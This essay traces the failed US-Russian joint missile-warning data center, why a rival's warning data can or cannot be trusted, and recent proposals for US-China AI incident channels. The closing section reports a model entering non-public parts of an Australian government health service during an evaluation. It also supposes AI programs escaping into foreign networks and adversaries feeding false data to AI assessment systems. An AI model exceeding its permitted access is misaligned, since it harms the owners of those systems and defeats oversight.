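Phase I would mostly have covered launches that the two countries already announced to each other under the 1988 agreement. For these, the center would have added confirmation that the rocket in flight was the one announced. Launches by third countries were to be added last, although American officials had used a North Korean launch to explain the project in 1998.

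Norwegian and American scientists together launched the Norwegian rocket of 1995, which flew about as high as an SLBM. The exchange would have covered it from Phase II if it counted as American. If it counted as Norwegian, only the last clause of Phase III would have applied, because the rocket flew north and did not cross Russia. In that case, American officers would have had to realize that a research rocket could frighten Russian radar crews.

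The memorandum also let either side volunteer information on other objects, such as satellites falling out of orbit, in support of Article 3 of the 1971 agreement. The center could have been the first routine channel for such reports.

Under a note to Phase II, the two sides would later consider sharing data on "missiles that intercept objects not located on the earth's surface". These are missile-defense interceptors, which Moscow and Washington were already arguing about.

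### Who would have run it

Each country would have appointed a head of the center, with equal rights and joint responsibility for the two heads. Each would also have supplied six crews of two officers, so four officers could have been on duty at any time. The center in Colorado had six officers and two translators on a shift. The staff list for Moscow includes no translators, and both English and Russian were working languages, so the officers would presumably have had to communicate in each other's language.

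The plan called for 16 Americans and 81 Russians. Of the Russians, 62 were guards, cooks, cleaners and electricians, which explains most of the imbalance. The staff would have worked in a renovated kindergarten at 16 Tayninskaya Street. Neither country could put its state symbols on the outer wall.

A Joint Commission would oversee the two heads, and its chief members would normally outrank them. It would meet at least twice a year and decide by agreement, and the heads would have to carry out its decisions. If it could not agree within 30 days, the question would go to the two governments. The commission could also amend the memorandum.

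The commission's most important power was over the timetable. It had to agree before Phase I could begin, after up to 100 days of testing, and again before each later phase. Either country could therefore have frozen the exchange at any stage without withdrawing from it. This was sensible protection for two wary militaries and probably made signing easier, but the center would have needed new political support at least three times after opening.

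### The memorandum of December 2000

The center would have reported what sensors detected after a rocket took off. A second memorandum covered information the launching country has before launch. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright had the memorandum with her in Vienna on November 27, 2000, but ran out of time to sign it, according to SpaceRef's *U.S. ready to sign space launch notification agreement*. She and the Russian foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, signed it in Brussels on December 16.

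It went well beyond the 1988 launch notification agreement:

| | 1988 agreement | Memorandum of December 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missiles | ICBMs and SLBMs | Range or peak height over 500 km; combat launches can be exempt |
| Space launches | Only if the rocket is an ICBM or SLBM | All, with some exceptions |
| Time of notice | At least 24 hours before the planned date | Between 30 days and 24 hours before the launch window |
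| Launch window | Four days | Four days, which the sender can extend with one hour's notice |
| After the launch | Nothing | A second notice within 48 hours |
| Other events | None | Voluntary notice of satellites forced from orbit and of experiments that could disturb warning radars |

Sources differ on the missile threshold. Alberque and colleagues write that a missile had to exceed 500 kilometers in both range and height. Bleek (2001), in *U.S., Russia Sign Missile- and Space-Launch Notification Deal*, cites an American official who had worked on the negotiations as saying that exceeding 500 kilometers in either was enough. SpaceRef's report gives the same threshold as Bleek.

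The second notice would have filled a small gap in the 1988 rule. If one missile flew on the first day of a four-day window and another appeared on the third, an officer watching for launches would want to know whether the first was the announced test. But the second notice could take up to 48 hours, so it might have come too late.

The US Air Force, Army and Marine Corps objected to the memorandum, and the Navy expressed strong concern, according to SpaceRef. Critics argued that having to give advance notice would make it harder to launch reconnaissance satellites quickly in an emergency. The exceptions for space launches, for which an official cited by Bleek gave national security as an example, would have met some of this objection. They would also have made the notification rule weakest in a crisis, when an unannounced rocket would worry the other side most.

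The system's designers had planned for 200 users so that other countries could join, according to a Russian Foreign Ministry fact sheet reproduced in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US-Russia MOU on Missile Launches* (2000). The ministry presented the memorandum as a contribution to the global missile-control plan that Russia had promoted since 1999. Alberque and colleagues think Russia promoted this sort of openness partly to reduce American enthusiasm for missile defense. If so, the center would have lost much of its appeal to Russia once the United States decided to build the defenses anyway.

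The two governments planned to send the new notices through the Moscow center, so the notices depended on a building that did not exist. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers already had the staff and the communications line to carry them.

### How the project stalled

The June 2000 memorandum took effect when it was signed, and the two sides intended to start operations a year later. A fact sheet distributed by the State Department in September 2000 still gave June 2001 as the starting date, with full operations in September 2001.

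Two articles of the agreement were obstacles to building the center. Article 9 split the costs equally but put off agreement on taxes and customs duties until the countries had settled the center's design. If Russia taxed American equipment at the border, the United States would pay more than half, with some of the money going to the Russian treasury. Article 15 also required them to agree on liability for damage, and construction, apart from design work, could not begin until those agreements were in force.

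By 2001 the project was stuck over taxes and liability. Philip Jamison, a Pentagon official, told a seminar that Russia insisted the United States pay taxes on the equipment and accept liability for the construction (Fox News, 2001). American officials did not want to set a precedent that could cause trouble elsewhere. Jamison thought testing could start at the end of 2002 if the two sides settled these questions within two months. The project had also lost momentum while Clinton was leaving office and George W. Bush's new administration was reviewing its policy toward Russia.

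Support in Washington was not unanimous either. At the same seminar, Geoffrey Forden of MIT said the United States should help Russia repair its own warning system instead. Hank Cooper, from a group that promotes missile defense, wanted to offer that help in return for Russian concessions on the defenses the United States planned to build.

Missile defense soon became the main quarrel between the two countries. In December 2001 Bush announced that the United States would leave the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses. According to Alberque and colleagues, Bush gave missile defense priority over joint risk reduction, and Russia refused to carry out the December 2000 memorandum while American work on missile defense with NATO continued. American officers still gave more mundane reasons. Aviation Week's *U.S.-Russian missile warning center on hold* attributes to Admiral James Ellis the view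 that cost-sharing and liability were among the unresolved issues.

In the fall of 2006, the two governments settled a similar liability dispute over a project to dispose of plutonium from weapons, and American officials hoped to copy the settlement for the center. *U.S.-Russian Missile Center Faces Another Hurdle* (Arms Control Today, 2007) reports that the following April, two Russian officials, speaking anonymously, gave a different reason for the delay. They said the center's fate was now tied to an American plan to put ten interceptors in Poland. Moscow was still interested, they said, but would not want to reveal sensitive information about its warning system to a country building those defenses. American officials were surprised, and one said he knew only of "relatively minor" and "resolvable" issues.

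The United States then tried to use the center to make its missile defenses more acceptable. At a meeting of foreign and defense ministers in October 2007, it offered to share warning data at centers in Moscow, near Brussels or both, according to a chronology from National Academies Press. The offer was packaged with assurances about the interceptors, so by accepting it, Russia might have appeared to accept the interceptors too.

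### The lawyers' meeting of June 2008

The best evidence about the legal dispute is a U.S. State Department cable that WikiLeaks published, *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008). Its summary calls the failure to settle liability and taxes "an impediment" to both memoranda since 2000. Jamison, who seven years earlier had hoped to settle the matter in two months, attended the meeting as deputy head of the American delegation.

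The Americans had based their draft on the plutonium settlement. Alexander Bavykin, who led the Russian side, doubted that rules written for nuclear material suited an ordinary building, and he asked what damage the Americans had in mind. John Arbogast, a State Department lawyer, suggested a drunken visitor who destroys computer equipment, an accident in the parking lot, or a design defect that makes a terrorist attack more damaging to the neighborhood.

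The delegations made good progress. Bavykin wrote a four-point paper. The Russians accepted, subject to approval by their superiors, that neither government would sue the other. They also agreed that American officials at the center would have the same immunities as embassy staff. The two sides still disagreed about American contractors. The US draft protected them from claims, while Bavykin wanted them to buy insurance and answer to Russian law. He said his ministry could not explain to the Russian parliament why firms should be immune.

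The Americans expected a US company to manage the project and Russian subcontractors to supply most of the workers. Both delegations agreed that Russian law would apply to the subcontractors, so they disagreed only about how to treat the American company and its employees.

The tax question was also unresolved. Bavykin saw no major problem, but a Russian colonel, Yevgeny Il'in, said that the decision belonged to the Finance Ministry and that the tax provisions should not cover contractors either. An American lawyer warned that the United States could then end up bearing more of the costs than Russia. Il'in and Bavykin would not promise an answer within two weeks. Bavykin also mentioned a "new JDEC site", so the two sides may have dropped the kindergarten as the site by then.

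Arbogast proposed another meeting in Moscow in early August. That month Russia and Georgia went to war, and relations between Washington and Moscow got much worse. The war may have ended the talks, as the Kosovo conflict had interrupted them in 1999, but the State Department's September 22 cable does not mention the war or whether the August meeting took place.

### Revival, expiry and abandonment

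Barack Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, tried again to establish the center. At their Moscow summit in July 2009, they said that experts were "intensifying dialogue" on the project, which was to become the basis for a multilateral system of launch notices. They returned to the subject in Washington on June 24, 2010. *Russia, U.S. Working on Joint Launch Notification* (Collina, 2010) describes how the project's purpose had changed by then. In 1998 American officials had wanted to make up for Russia's weak warning system, but by 2010 they saw data sharing as a step toward cooperation on missile defense.

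This gave the center new supporters but also new opponents. Senator Susan Collins cited reports that the administration was secretly negotiating limits on American defenses, which Defense Secretary Robert Gates denied. Moscow was willing to share some data, and in 2007 and 2008 it had offered data from its radars in Azerbaijan and southern Russia to help monitor Iranian missile tests. That offer would have shown the Americans what two chosen radars could detect without revealing what the whole Russian system missed.

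The ten-year memorandum ran out in the middle of this effort, in June 2010. The two governments could have extended it by mutual agreement for five years at a time, but no extension is on the public record. The U.S. State Department's *Current Treaties and Agreements* still included both memoranda in 2008. In their statement of June 24, 2010, about three weeks after the ten years were up, Obama and Medvedev promised "to establish a mechanism to exchange data" and said that experts would meet soon "to begin this process". If they had just renewed the old memorandum, they would probably have mentioned it. Collina, writing that July, called the center unrealized and reported no extension.

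The memorandum therefore almost certainly lapsed. The only reason for doubt is that the Joint Commission worked confidentially, so the two sides could have extended the memorandum without announcing it. Even if they did, there was no center for it to govern.

The talks continued for some time without substantial progress. Alberque and colleagues write that the two sides abandoned them in the wake of Russia's violation of the INF Treaty. Washington formally accused Russia of the violation in July 2014, a few months after Russia annexed Crimea. Either event would have been enough to end a project that required American officers to work in a Russian Defense Ministry facility, and it is hard to say which mattered more.

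### Legal obstacles or lack of will

The legal obstacles were real. Article 15 barred construction, and officials from both countries treated taxes and liability as problems from 2001 to 2008. Disagreement over these issues also held up other American work in Russia, including the plutonium project. American officials reasonably feared that a concession on one small building would cost them money on much larger programs.

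However, the two governments could have overcome these obstacles if they had badly wanted the center. They could have lifted the ban on construction at any time by agreeing to amend the memorandum through the Joint Commission. In 1999 they had opened a working center in Colorado less than four months after signing a statement, with the United States paying. The plutonium settlement gave them a model for the liability agreement, but they did not present a draft until May 2008.

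The December 2000 notices are perhaps stronger evidence. They needed no new building or contractors and almost no imported equipment, and the two countries could have sent them through the risk reduction centers. They never did, and Alberque and colleagues attribute Russia's refusal to missile defense, which is unrelated to taxes.

The most likely explanation is that legal problems delayed the center at first, and neither government cared enough to overrule its lawyers while relations were good. By the time a legal solution was close, Russia had a strategic reason to hesitate. There is less evidence that either government used the legal dispute as a cover. The strongest support comes from interviews in 2007, but the officials interviewed said Moscow was still interested, and a year later Bavykin told the Americans that it was important to have the center working soon.

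The Clinton Library has identified about 3,564 pages on the negotiations, most of which remain closed for national security reasons. These might eventually show why the negotiators left taxes and liability unresolved. They would not show why their successors took so long over those issues, because the library's files end in January 2001.

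## Whether a rival's warning data can be believed

Even if the Moscow center had opened, Russian officers might not have believed the American reports when they most needed them. Geoffrey Forden, a co-author of the 2000 article on false alarms, made this objection in a 2001 study for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. He called the center "inherently ineffective" and wanted the United States to help Russia improve its own warning satellites instead. He argued that Russian leaders would be confident that no American missiles were on their way only if those satellites were improved.

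Forden had worked on the same problem at the Congressional Budget Office. The office's *Improving Russia's Access to Early-Warning Information* (1998) came out the day after Clinton and Yeltsin promised to share data. It notes that American satellite data would pass through American ground stations first, so Russian leaders could doubt that Washington would warn them of its own attack.

The office described a trade-off between how soon Russia could get better warning data and how much it could trust them. The United States could start sending its own data within about a year, for roughly $5 million over five years, but Russia would have no control over the source. If the United States instead paid for Russia to build and launch better satellites, the work would take longer and cost about $1.34 billion, but Russian engineers could test every part themselves.

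### Gaps in Russia's satellite coverage

Russia's main warning satellites in the 1990s, called Oko, flew in elongated orbits that took them about 32,000 kilometers above northern Europe. From there they saw the American missile fields almost edge-on, so a rising missile stood out against black space. This allowed Russia to use simpler sensors, but each satellite could watch the fields for only about a quarter of its orbit, so several had to take turns. The Congressional Budget Office calculated that the six satellites Russia had in September 1998 covered the fields for less than 17 hours a day, even if all of them worked perfectly. Most of the older ones had drifted far out of position, so the real figure may have been much lower.

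The Oko satellites watched only the continental United States. A second type, in geostationary orbit (which keeps a satellite above one point on the equator), was supposed to cover the oceans. In early 2000 Forden and colleagues counted only one that still worked, and it could see only a small part of the Earth. They concluded that missiles from American submarines in the Pacific could pass through a gap between Russian radars and hit Moscow without warning.

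When its radars detected the Norwegian research rocket in January 1995, Russia still had a full set of Oko satellites, which could show that no missiles had left the American fields. Forden wanted to restore that ability.

The satellite fleet kept shrinking after 2000. By February 2015 Russia had lost all its warning satellites, according to the *Blog archive* of Pavel Podvig's website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces. Russia launched the first of a new type, Tundra, that November. These satellites can apparently look straight down and detect a missile against the Earth. RussianSpaceWeb's *Design and operation of the EKS Kupol system* cites a Russian deputy defense minister who said in 2019 that the new system had detected 64 ballistic missile launches and 136 attempted space launches in trials. But in *A Route to Armageddon* (2022), Theodore Postol of MIT, who wrote the 2000 article with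 Forden and Podvig, described "severe technical shortfalls" in Russia's space-based sensors.

Russia planned ten Tundra satellites but has launched six, the last in November 2022, and outside experts disagree about how many still work. In *The space segment of the Russian early-warning system* (2025), Podvig estimated in December that only one might still work, because the others had stopped making the orbit corrections he expected. Other satellite trackers objected that four of the satellites had started drifting west at about the same time, around September 2025, which suggested a planned move, and that these four were still sending radio signals typical of working satellites.

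Podvig conceded in *Russian early-warning satellites may not be dead yet* (2026) that he might have "jumped the gun", though he still thought the lack of regular corrections was a bad sign. According to his site's *Early warning* page, four satellites could probably watch all the likely launch areas continuously, but reliable detection would probably take ten.

Russia's radars have improved much more clearly than its satellites. New stations have filled most of the holes that worried Forden, although Ukrainian drones apparently damaged both radars at Armavir, in southern Russia, in May 2024. Podvig did not know whether they were working again when he wrote *Russian early-warning radar network in 2026* (2026). The gaps in satellite coverage matter partly because of Russia's nuclear doctrine. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) lists five conditions under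 which Russia says it might use nuclear weapons. The first is that it receives "reliable data" on ballistic missiles launched at Russia or its allies, but none of the five defines what makes data reliable.

### How much a denial is worth

Suppose a Russian satellite reports an attack, and the Americans at the joint center say that there has been no launch. How much should this reassure the Russians? It depends on how likely the Americans would be to say the same thing during a real attack:

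Odds of attack after a message = odds before × (chance of that message if there is an attack ÷ chance of it if there is none)

Odds here are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose a Russian officer thinks, before any alarm, that the chance an American attack is under way is 1 in 10,000. The officer's detector catches 95% of attacks and gives a false alarm 0.1% of the time when there is none. An alarm is 950 times as likely during an attack as otherwise (0.95 ÷ 0.001), so it raises the odds of an attack from 1:9,999 to 950:9,999, a probability of about 8.7%. An attack is still unlikely because attacks are so rare, but no government would ignore a risk that large.

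Now the officer asks the Americans. If they are honest but their sensors miss 5% of launches, they will report "no launch" in 5% of attacks and almost always when there is no attack. A "no launch" report therefore multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.05, which lowers the probability to about 0.5%.

However, Forden objects that a government that had just launched a surprise attack would presumably lie about it. If it would always deny its own attack, the officer would hear "no launch" whether or not it had attacked. The odds would be multiplied by 1 and the probability would stay at 8.7%, so the officer would learn nothing from the center.

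In an intermediate case, Russian officers at the center would notice tampering with the American data half the time. They would then receive a clean report in half of all attacks, so if they notice nothing, the probability of an attack falls to about 4.5%.

The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a crisis in which the officer initially thinks the chance of an attack is 1 in 100.

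| What the officer knows | Ordinary day | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.01% | 1% |
| Own detector gives an alarm | 8.7% | 91% |
| Alarm, then "no launch" from an honest partner | 0.5% | 32% |
| Alarm, then "no launch" from a partner who would always deny its own attack | 8.7% | 91% |
| Alarm, then "no launch", when tampering would be noticed half the time | 4.5% | 83% |

The "honest partner" is a slightly odd idea, because American officers would have to pass on whatever their sensors detect even while their own government is attacking. For the data to be as reassuring as an honest partner's, the Russians would have to notice tampering 95% of the time.

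The crisis column is more worrying. Even an honest denial leaves the officer thinking there is about a one in three chance of an attack, and a denial that might be a lie barely helps. Podvig reached a similar conclusion without numbers. In *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* (2004), he wrote that the center would probably have helped to explain the Norwegian rocket but might not help in a serious crisis, when each side would have reasons to doubt the other.

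A joint center could also make a false alarm more dangerous if its link failed. Suppose the link fails 1% of the time on ordinary days but half the time during an attack, because the attacker would cut it. Losing the link after an alarm would then multiply the odds of an attack by 50, raising the probability from 8.7% to about 83%. Links do fail for innocent reasons, as the usual line between the two militaries did on September 11, 2001.

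### Can the data be made more believable?

Forden's objection applies only to the partner's own missiles. If Iran launched a missile, Washington would normally have little reason to hide it from Moscow, so Moscow could trust the report about as much as one from an honest partner. Forden accepted a version of this argument in his Cato study, which suggests that joint centers could calm tensions among China, India and Pakistan because the United States and Russia could supply data about a conflict in which they were not involved.

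Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, made the best-known estimate of how well the American and Russian warning systems could work together. In The Christian Science Monitor's *US and Russia nukes* (2004), he said that their combined performance would be "20 to 70 percent better" than that of either system alone. He based this on simulations he ran with Russian scientists in the mid-1990s, in which various countries fired missiles from the Middle East to Europe on different paths. American satellites would detect the launches, and Russian radars, which stretched from the Baltics to Azerbaijan, would track many of the missiles.

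It is unclear from the interview whether "better" meant more launches detected, earlier detection or something else, so the figure is hard to use. Blair also seems to assume that both sides share their data honestly, which is reasonable for an Iranian missile but not for an American one. His estimate therefore supports cooperating against third countries but does not answer Forden.

Some Russians apparently wanted to start with third countries because they thought they had a better chance of getting good data about a country like Iran than about the routes American missiles would take. John Steinbruner, a University of Maryland scholar, reported this in *The Significance of Joint Missile Surveillance* (2001), which he wrote for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, whose study group included Americans, Canadians and Russians. He found the Russians' judgment hard to dispute.

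Missiles launched from submerged submarines are an exception, because their nationality is not obvious and an American attacker might falsely claim that its own missile was Chinese.

For the partner's own missiles, the obvious remedy is to share more data. Steinbruner worried that the filtered reports planned for Moscow could breed suspicion. They gave no margins of error, so Russian officers would have had trouble comparing them with their own data. The reports were also too coarse to show some important details. Rounding a missile's direction to the nearest degree can shift the predicted impact point by about 55 kilometers after a flight of 10,000 kilometers, and a report of "multiple" missiles could mean two or two hundred.

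Steinbruner wanted both countries to share radar signals, infrared sensor output and the algorithms that turn them into tracks, at the same moment and with the same precision. They could still keep secret how the sensors were built. He admitted that the United States would lose the ability to surprise Russia with a first strike, but he thought sharing was worth that loss. The Pentagon was unlikely to agree, and Steinbruner did not expect either government to go that far on its own initiative.

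Raw data should be harder to fake than a finished report, because the forger has to invent a whole scene with believable clouds and sunlight, though faking it is still possible. In November 1979 a simulated attack that appeared on NORAD's displays convinced trained officers for several minutes, although nobody was trying to deceive them. A recording of a quiet morning might be easier to pass off as live, unless the Russians could compare it with something they had observed themselves.

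The most useful check on an American denial would be Russia's own radars. Missiles coming over the horizon should appear on radar about 15 minutes before impact. Suppose, again with an invented number, that the radars would detect 90% of attacks. If they show nothing by then, the 8.7% chance of an attack falls to about 0.9%, and no American could have tampered with that evidence. But Russian leaders would have to spend several of their few minutes waiting. A denial that only halves the odds of an attack could still be valuable if it persuades them to wait.

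Supporters of the center also had some hope that regular contact would build trust. Jon Wolfsthal of the Carnegie Endowment told The Christian Science Monitor that the New Year watch in Colorado had "built a lot of trust" between the two countries' warning officers. Routine exchanges could also give the American reports a record of accuracy.

A good record has limited value, however, because it shows how a partner behaves when it is not attacking. A government planning a surprise attack would share honest data until the day of the attack. It might not even tell its officers in Moscow about the plan, and they would then pass on false data in good faith. Steinbruner thought the center would probably be modestly helpful on normal days, but he feared that a center which seemed successful and then failed in a crisis would be "a potential catastrophe waiting to happen".

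### Would better Russian satellites be safer?

Forden proposed repairing Russia's warning system, but Podvig argued in 2004 that this would probably increase the risk of an accidental launch, because it would add complexity and make commanders more confident in the system. The Soviet system always had gaps, he wrote, so Soviet commanders never trusted it enough to launch missiles on its warning alone. Americans had a much better system and might be less inclined to question it if it failed badly.

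The formula partly supports him. If the officer's detector gave false alarms 1% of the time instead of 0.1%, an alarm would raise the estimated probability of an attack to only about 0.9%. An officer who knows the equipment is poor should dismiss many of its alarms. Vladimir Dvorkin, the retired Russian general, told The Christian Science Monitor that Russia's system was "less trustworthy" than the American one but would never be the only basis for a launch.

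But Forden was mainly interested in whether satellites could show that no attack was under way. In 1995 the alarm came from radar, and the satellites helped by showing no launches from the American missile fields. Satellites that work badly cannot give that reassurance. Podvig also conceded that launching on warning could become Russia's main option in a serious crisis, when other information already pointed to an attack. In such a crisis, officers would also be least likely to dismiss an alarm. Forden seems right that working satellites would make Russia safer in a crisis, provided they rarely give false alarms, but Podvig is right that their benefit is not obvious on an ordinary day.

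### Which messages rivals can believe

A government judging a rival's warning data should ask whether a rival planning an attack would send the same data, and whether it could do so without being caught. Notices of missile tests are fairly credible, since a false one could disguise only a single launch.

A report that a third country has launched a missile from its own territory is also believable, at least when the reporting government is not hoping to draw its rival into a fight.

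Admissions are believable for a different reason. If Washington tells Moscow that it has launched a missile by accident, it gives Moscow warning time that an attacker would want to withhold. Moscow should therefore believe that the missile is coming. It cannot be sure that the launch was an accident, but that becomes much easier to believe if no more missiles follow.

A government that fears it is under attack wants to hear that its rival has launched nothing, but an attacker would say the same. On an ordinary day the denial may still help, because an attack was already very unlikely and the receiver mostly needs a reason to wait for its radar data. In a crisis, the denial should count for very little unless the receiver can check it.

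## AI-driven crisis assessments and the first government channels for AI incidents

Missile-warning officers judge whether a rocket is in the air and where it is heading. In a crisis, leaders also want to know what the rival government intends, and AI systems will probably help them guess. An AI-driven crisis assessment is any such judgment that an AI system has shaped, even if a person wrote the conclusion. For example, an AI system that picks 50 of 10,000 intercepted messages for an analyst to read has shaped the analyst's report.

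In June 2026 Trump signed a directive to speed up the use of AI by American "warfighters and intelligence professionals" (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, 2026). No government seems to have published details of a system that rates a rival's intentions in a crisis, so the following example is invented.

Suppose the United States and China are in a standoff over Taiwan. An American system reads satellite images, ship positions, intercepted messages and news reports. Every hour it writes a one-page summary for commanders and estimates the chance that China will attack within 48 hours. On Monday the estimate is 1%, and on Tuesday it jumps to 56%. If the jump is a mistake, there are three likely causes:

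- **Bad input.** The system received wrong information. For instance, someone put today's date on satellite images of last year's landing exercise, much as software put a simulated attack on NORAD's live displays in November 1979.
- **Faulty inference.** The system drew the wrong conclusion from the information it had. Suppose three reports arrive that China is calling up reservists, and each is five times as likely if an attack is coming. If the system treats them as independent, it multiplies the odds of an attack by 125 and arrives at 56%. If all three go back to one social media post, it should multiply the odds by only 5, which gives about 5%.
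- **Tampering.** Someone misled the system on purpose. A third country that wanted a war could plant false messages where American intelligence would collect them. China could do the opposite and feed the system reassuring material before a real attack.

These mistakes would often be harder to catch than a false missile warning. During the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, American officers checked the raw sensor data and found no missiles. No sensor can show that a government does not intend to attack, so a wrong estimate of its intentions could go uncorrected for days. The other side might see only the consequences, such as ships leaving port, and would not know that an AI system had contributed to the decision.

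In July 2026 the European Leadership Network, a think tank that works on European security, proposed minimum safeguards in its commentary *Beyond the Rome Declaration*. Leaders should know when an AI system generated an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence levels, and have the authority and time to disregard it. These safeguards would help most against faulty inference, because a commander who asked about the three reports might discover their common origin, and less against tampering, because a good forgery would also hold up under a commander's questions.

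### From the 2024 statement to the incident channel

The United States and China have come closest to an agreement on this subject, though neither of their two main steps deals directly with crisis assessments. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The European Leadership Network calls this an encouraging precedent but notes that the statement did not define how the commitment should work in practice. The commitment also applies only to the final decision, so a president who personally ordered a strike because of a mistaken 56% estimate would not have violated it.

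The United States and China had begun talks on AI risks a few months earlier, at a meeting in Geneva in May 2024 (Ruhl 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*). When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two presidents agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua 2026, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*). The first session took place that September during trade talks in the United States, and the Chinese commerce ministry announced it on September 24 (Global Times 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*).

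Xi was in Washington on a state visit at the time. When the visit ended on September 25, the two governments published separate accounts of what they had agreed. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes its passage on AI in full. Xinhua published *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Both governments' accounts announce a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents.

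The two accounts differ slightly. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI, while the Chinese text uses "AI". Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" instead, so the two governments probably mean the same thing. But "superintelligence" usually refers to systems far more capable than people, which would exclude a program that summarizes intercepted messages. An official deciding whether to send an alert would need to know which meaning applies. The White House also promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese text has "in November 2026".

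The Chinese text adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". This commitment appears in a separate paragraph after the eight numbered points, one of which covers the AI channel, so the memorandum and the channel are probably separate projects.

In a speech in New York on November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to a Reuters report carried in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and said they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. Bessent was speaking only for Washington,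 and China's public summary of the agreement does not mention testing or human judgment.

### What Shenzhen produced and left open

Bessent expected the Shenzhen meetings of November 18–19 to move the dialogue forward. Trump and Xi met there for an hour on November 19, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC afterwards that they had discussed superintelligence and thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails". He said they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of the technology. Three days earlier, his administration had announced tighter limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips.

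The promised November session may not have taken place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on November 17 that the governments had not announced a date, and no report of a session seems to have appeared since. Officials may have met quietly, though that would be a little surprising because China publicly announced the September session. The governments may instead count the presidents' conversation as the exchange. The next obvious occasion is December's G20 summit in Miami, where Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, expects Trump and Xi to meet again.

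The incident channel therefore remains mostly a promise. Its biggest gap is that neither government has said what counts as an incident. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. The company found no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual patients. If an American model did the same to a Chinese government server, Chinese officials could easily mistake it for espionage, and an early message from Washington might prevent a dangerous quarrel. But it is unclear whether an intrusion that harmed nobody would count as serious. Washington could also send the message only if the company had noticed the intrusion and reported it.

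Neither government has named an office to run the channel or said whether anyone will be on duty at night. Bessent talked about swift notification but gave no deadline. No public document requires the receiving side to reply or explains what should happen after an alert.

Neither text states whether the channel covers military systems. This matters most for crisis assessments, which military and intelligence agencies would mainly produce. If the channel covers only commercial models, it would not cover a wrong AI estimate of Chinese intentions produced inside the Pentagon. The planned military memorandum might cover military systems, but ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the Chinese statement announcing it as light on details.

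Nothing comparable seems to exist between Washington and Moscow. The three-way declaration from Shenzhen, reproduced in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. Putin said it set no ambitious goals, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The nearest equivalent is the 2013 cyber channel, which runs through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. An American official could use it to tell Moscow that an AI program had escaped into Russian networks, but neither government has promised to send such messages.

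### Four proposals

Researchers have been more specific than the governments. Ruhl, who manages a fund for reducing catastrophic risks, proposed an AI hotline in Lawfare, an online publication on national security law. He based it on the US–Soviet agreements of 1963 and 1971. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has published two proposals. Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, drafted after the Beijing summit in May 2026, describes a line for urgent technical notices. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends a standing dialogue modeled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. The European Leadership Network prefers adapting existing nuclear diplomacy tools.

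| Proposal | Trigger | Operator | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI hotline (Ruhl) | Accidents and unexpected behavior; perhaps also notice of major training runs and new AI-enabled military systems | A new line or the existing hotlines | Civilian and military AI |
| Notification channel (Elmgren and Koh) | A malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behavior that endangers life or property and needs an urgent large-scale response | Civilian agencies, for example the two foreign ministries with technical partners | Technical facts about shared risks; voluntary |
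| Standing dialogue (Godek and Elmgren) | For the two sides to define together | A coordinating group with subgroups of officials, industry and cybersecurity representatives | Definitions, routine information, notices and reviews after incidents, for civilian and military AI |
| Adapted tools (European Leadership Network) | AI incidents, cyber disruption, and exercises with autonomous or dual-capable systems | Existing hotlines and forums, with new hotlines where none exist | Mainly nuclear-armed states, including their AI-generated assessments |

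Only the European Leadership Network explicitly addresses crisis assessments. It wants the five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including Russia, to agree on how to treat AI-generated assessments in warning systems, without asking them to reveal sensitive nuclear systems. It also recommends that each state regularly review whether anyone could corrupt the data or outputs of such systems and whether people can still override them.

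Elmgren and Koh's channel would exclude most mistaken assessments. A wrong estimate of Chinese intentions would rarely need a large-scale emergency response, and explaining it would mean discussing intelligence, which they want to keep out of the channel. This is a sensible limit for a first agreement, because each added topic would give the two governments another reason to argue. But even if the channel worked as intended, it might not help in the Taiwan example.

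Ruhl's hotline could help with crisis assessments indirectly. In one of his scenarios, an American autonomous system malfunctions or loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. Washington might want to tell the Chinese military that the system's actions are unintended. That message would then be useful to the people or AI systems assessing American intentions in Beijing.

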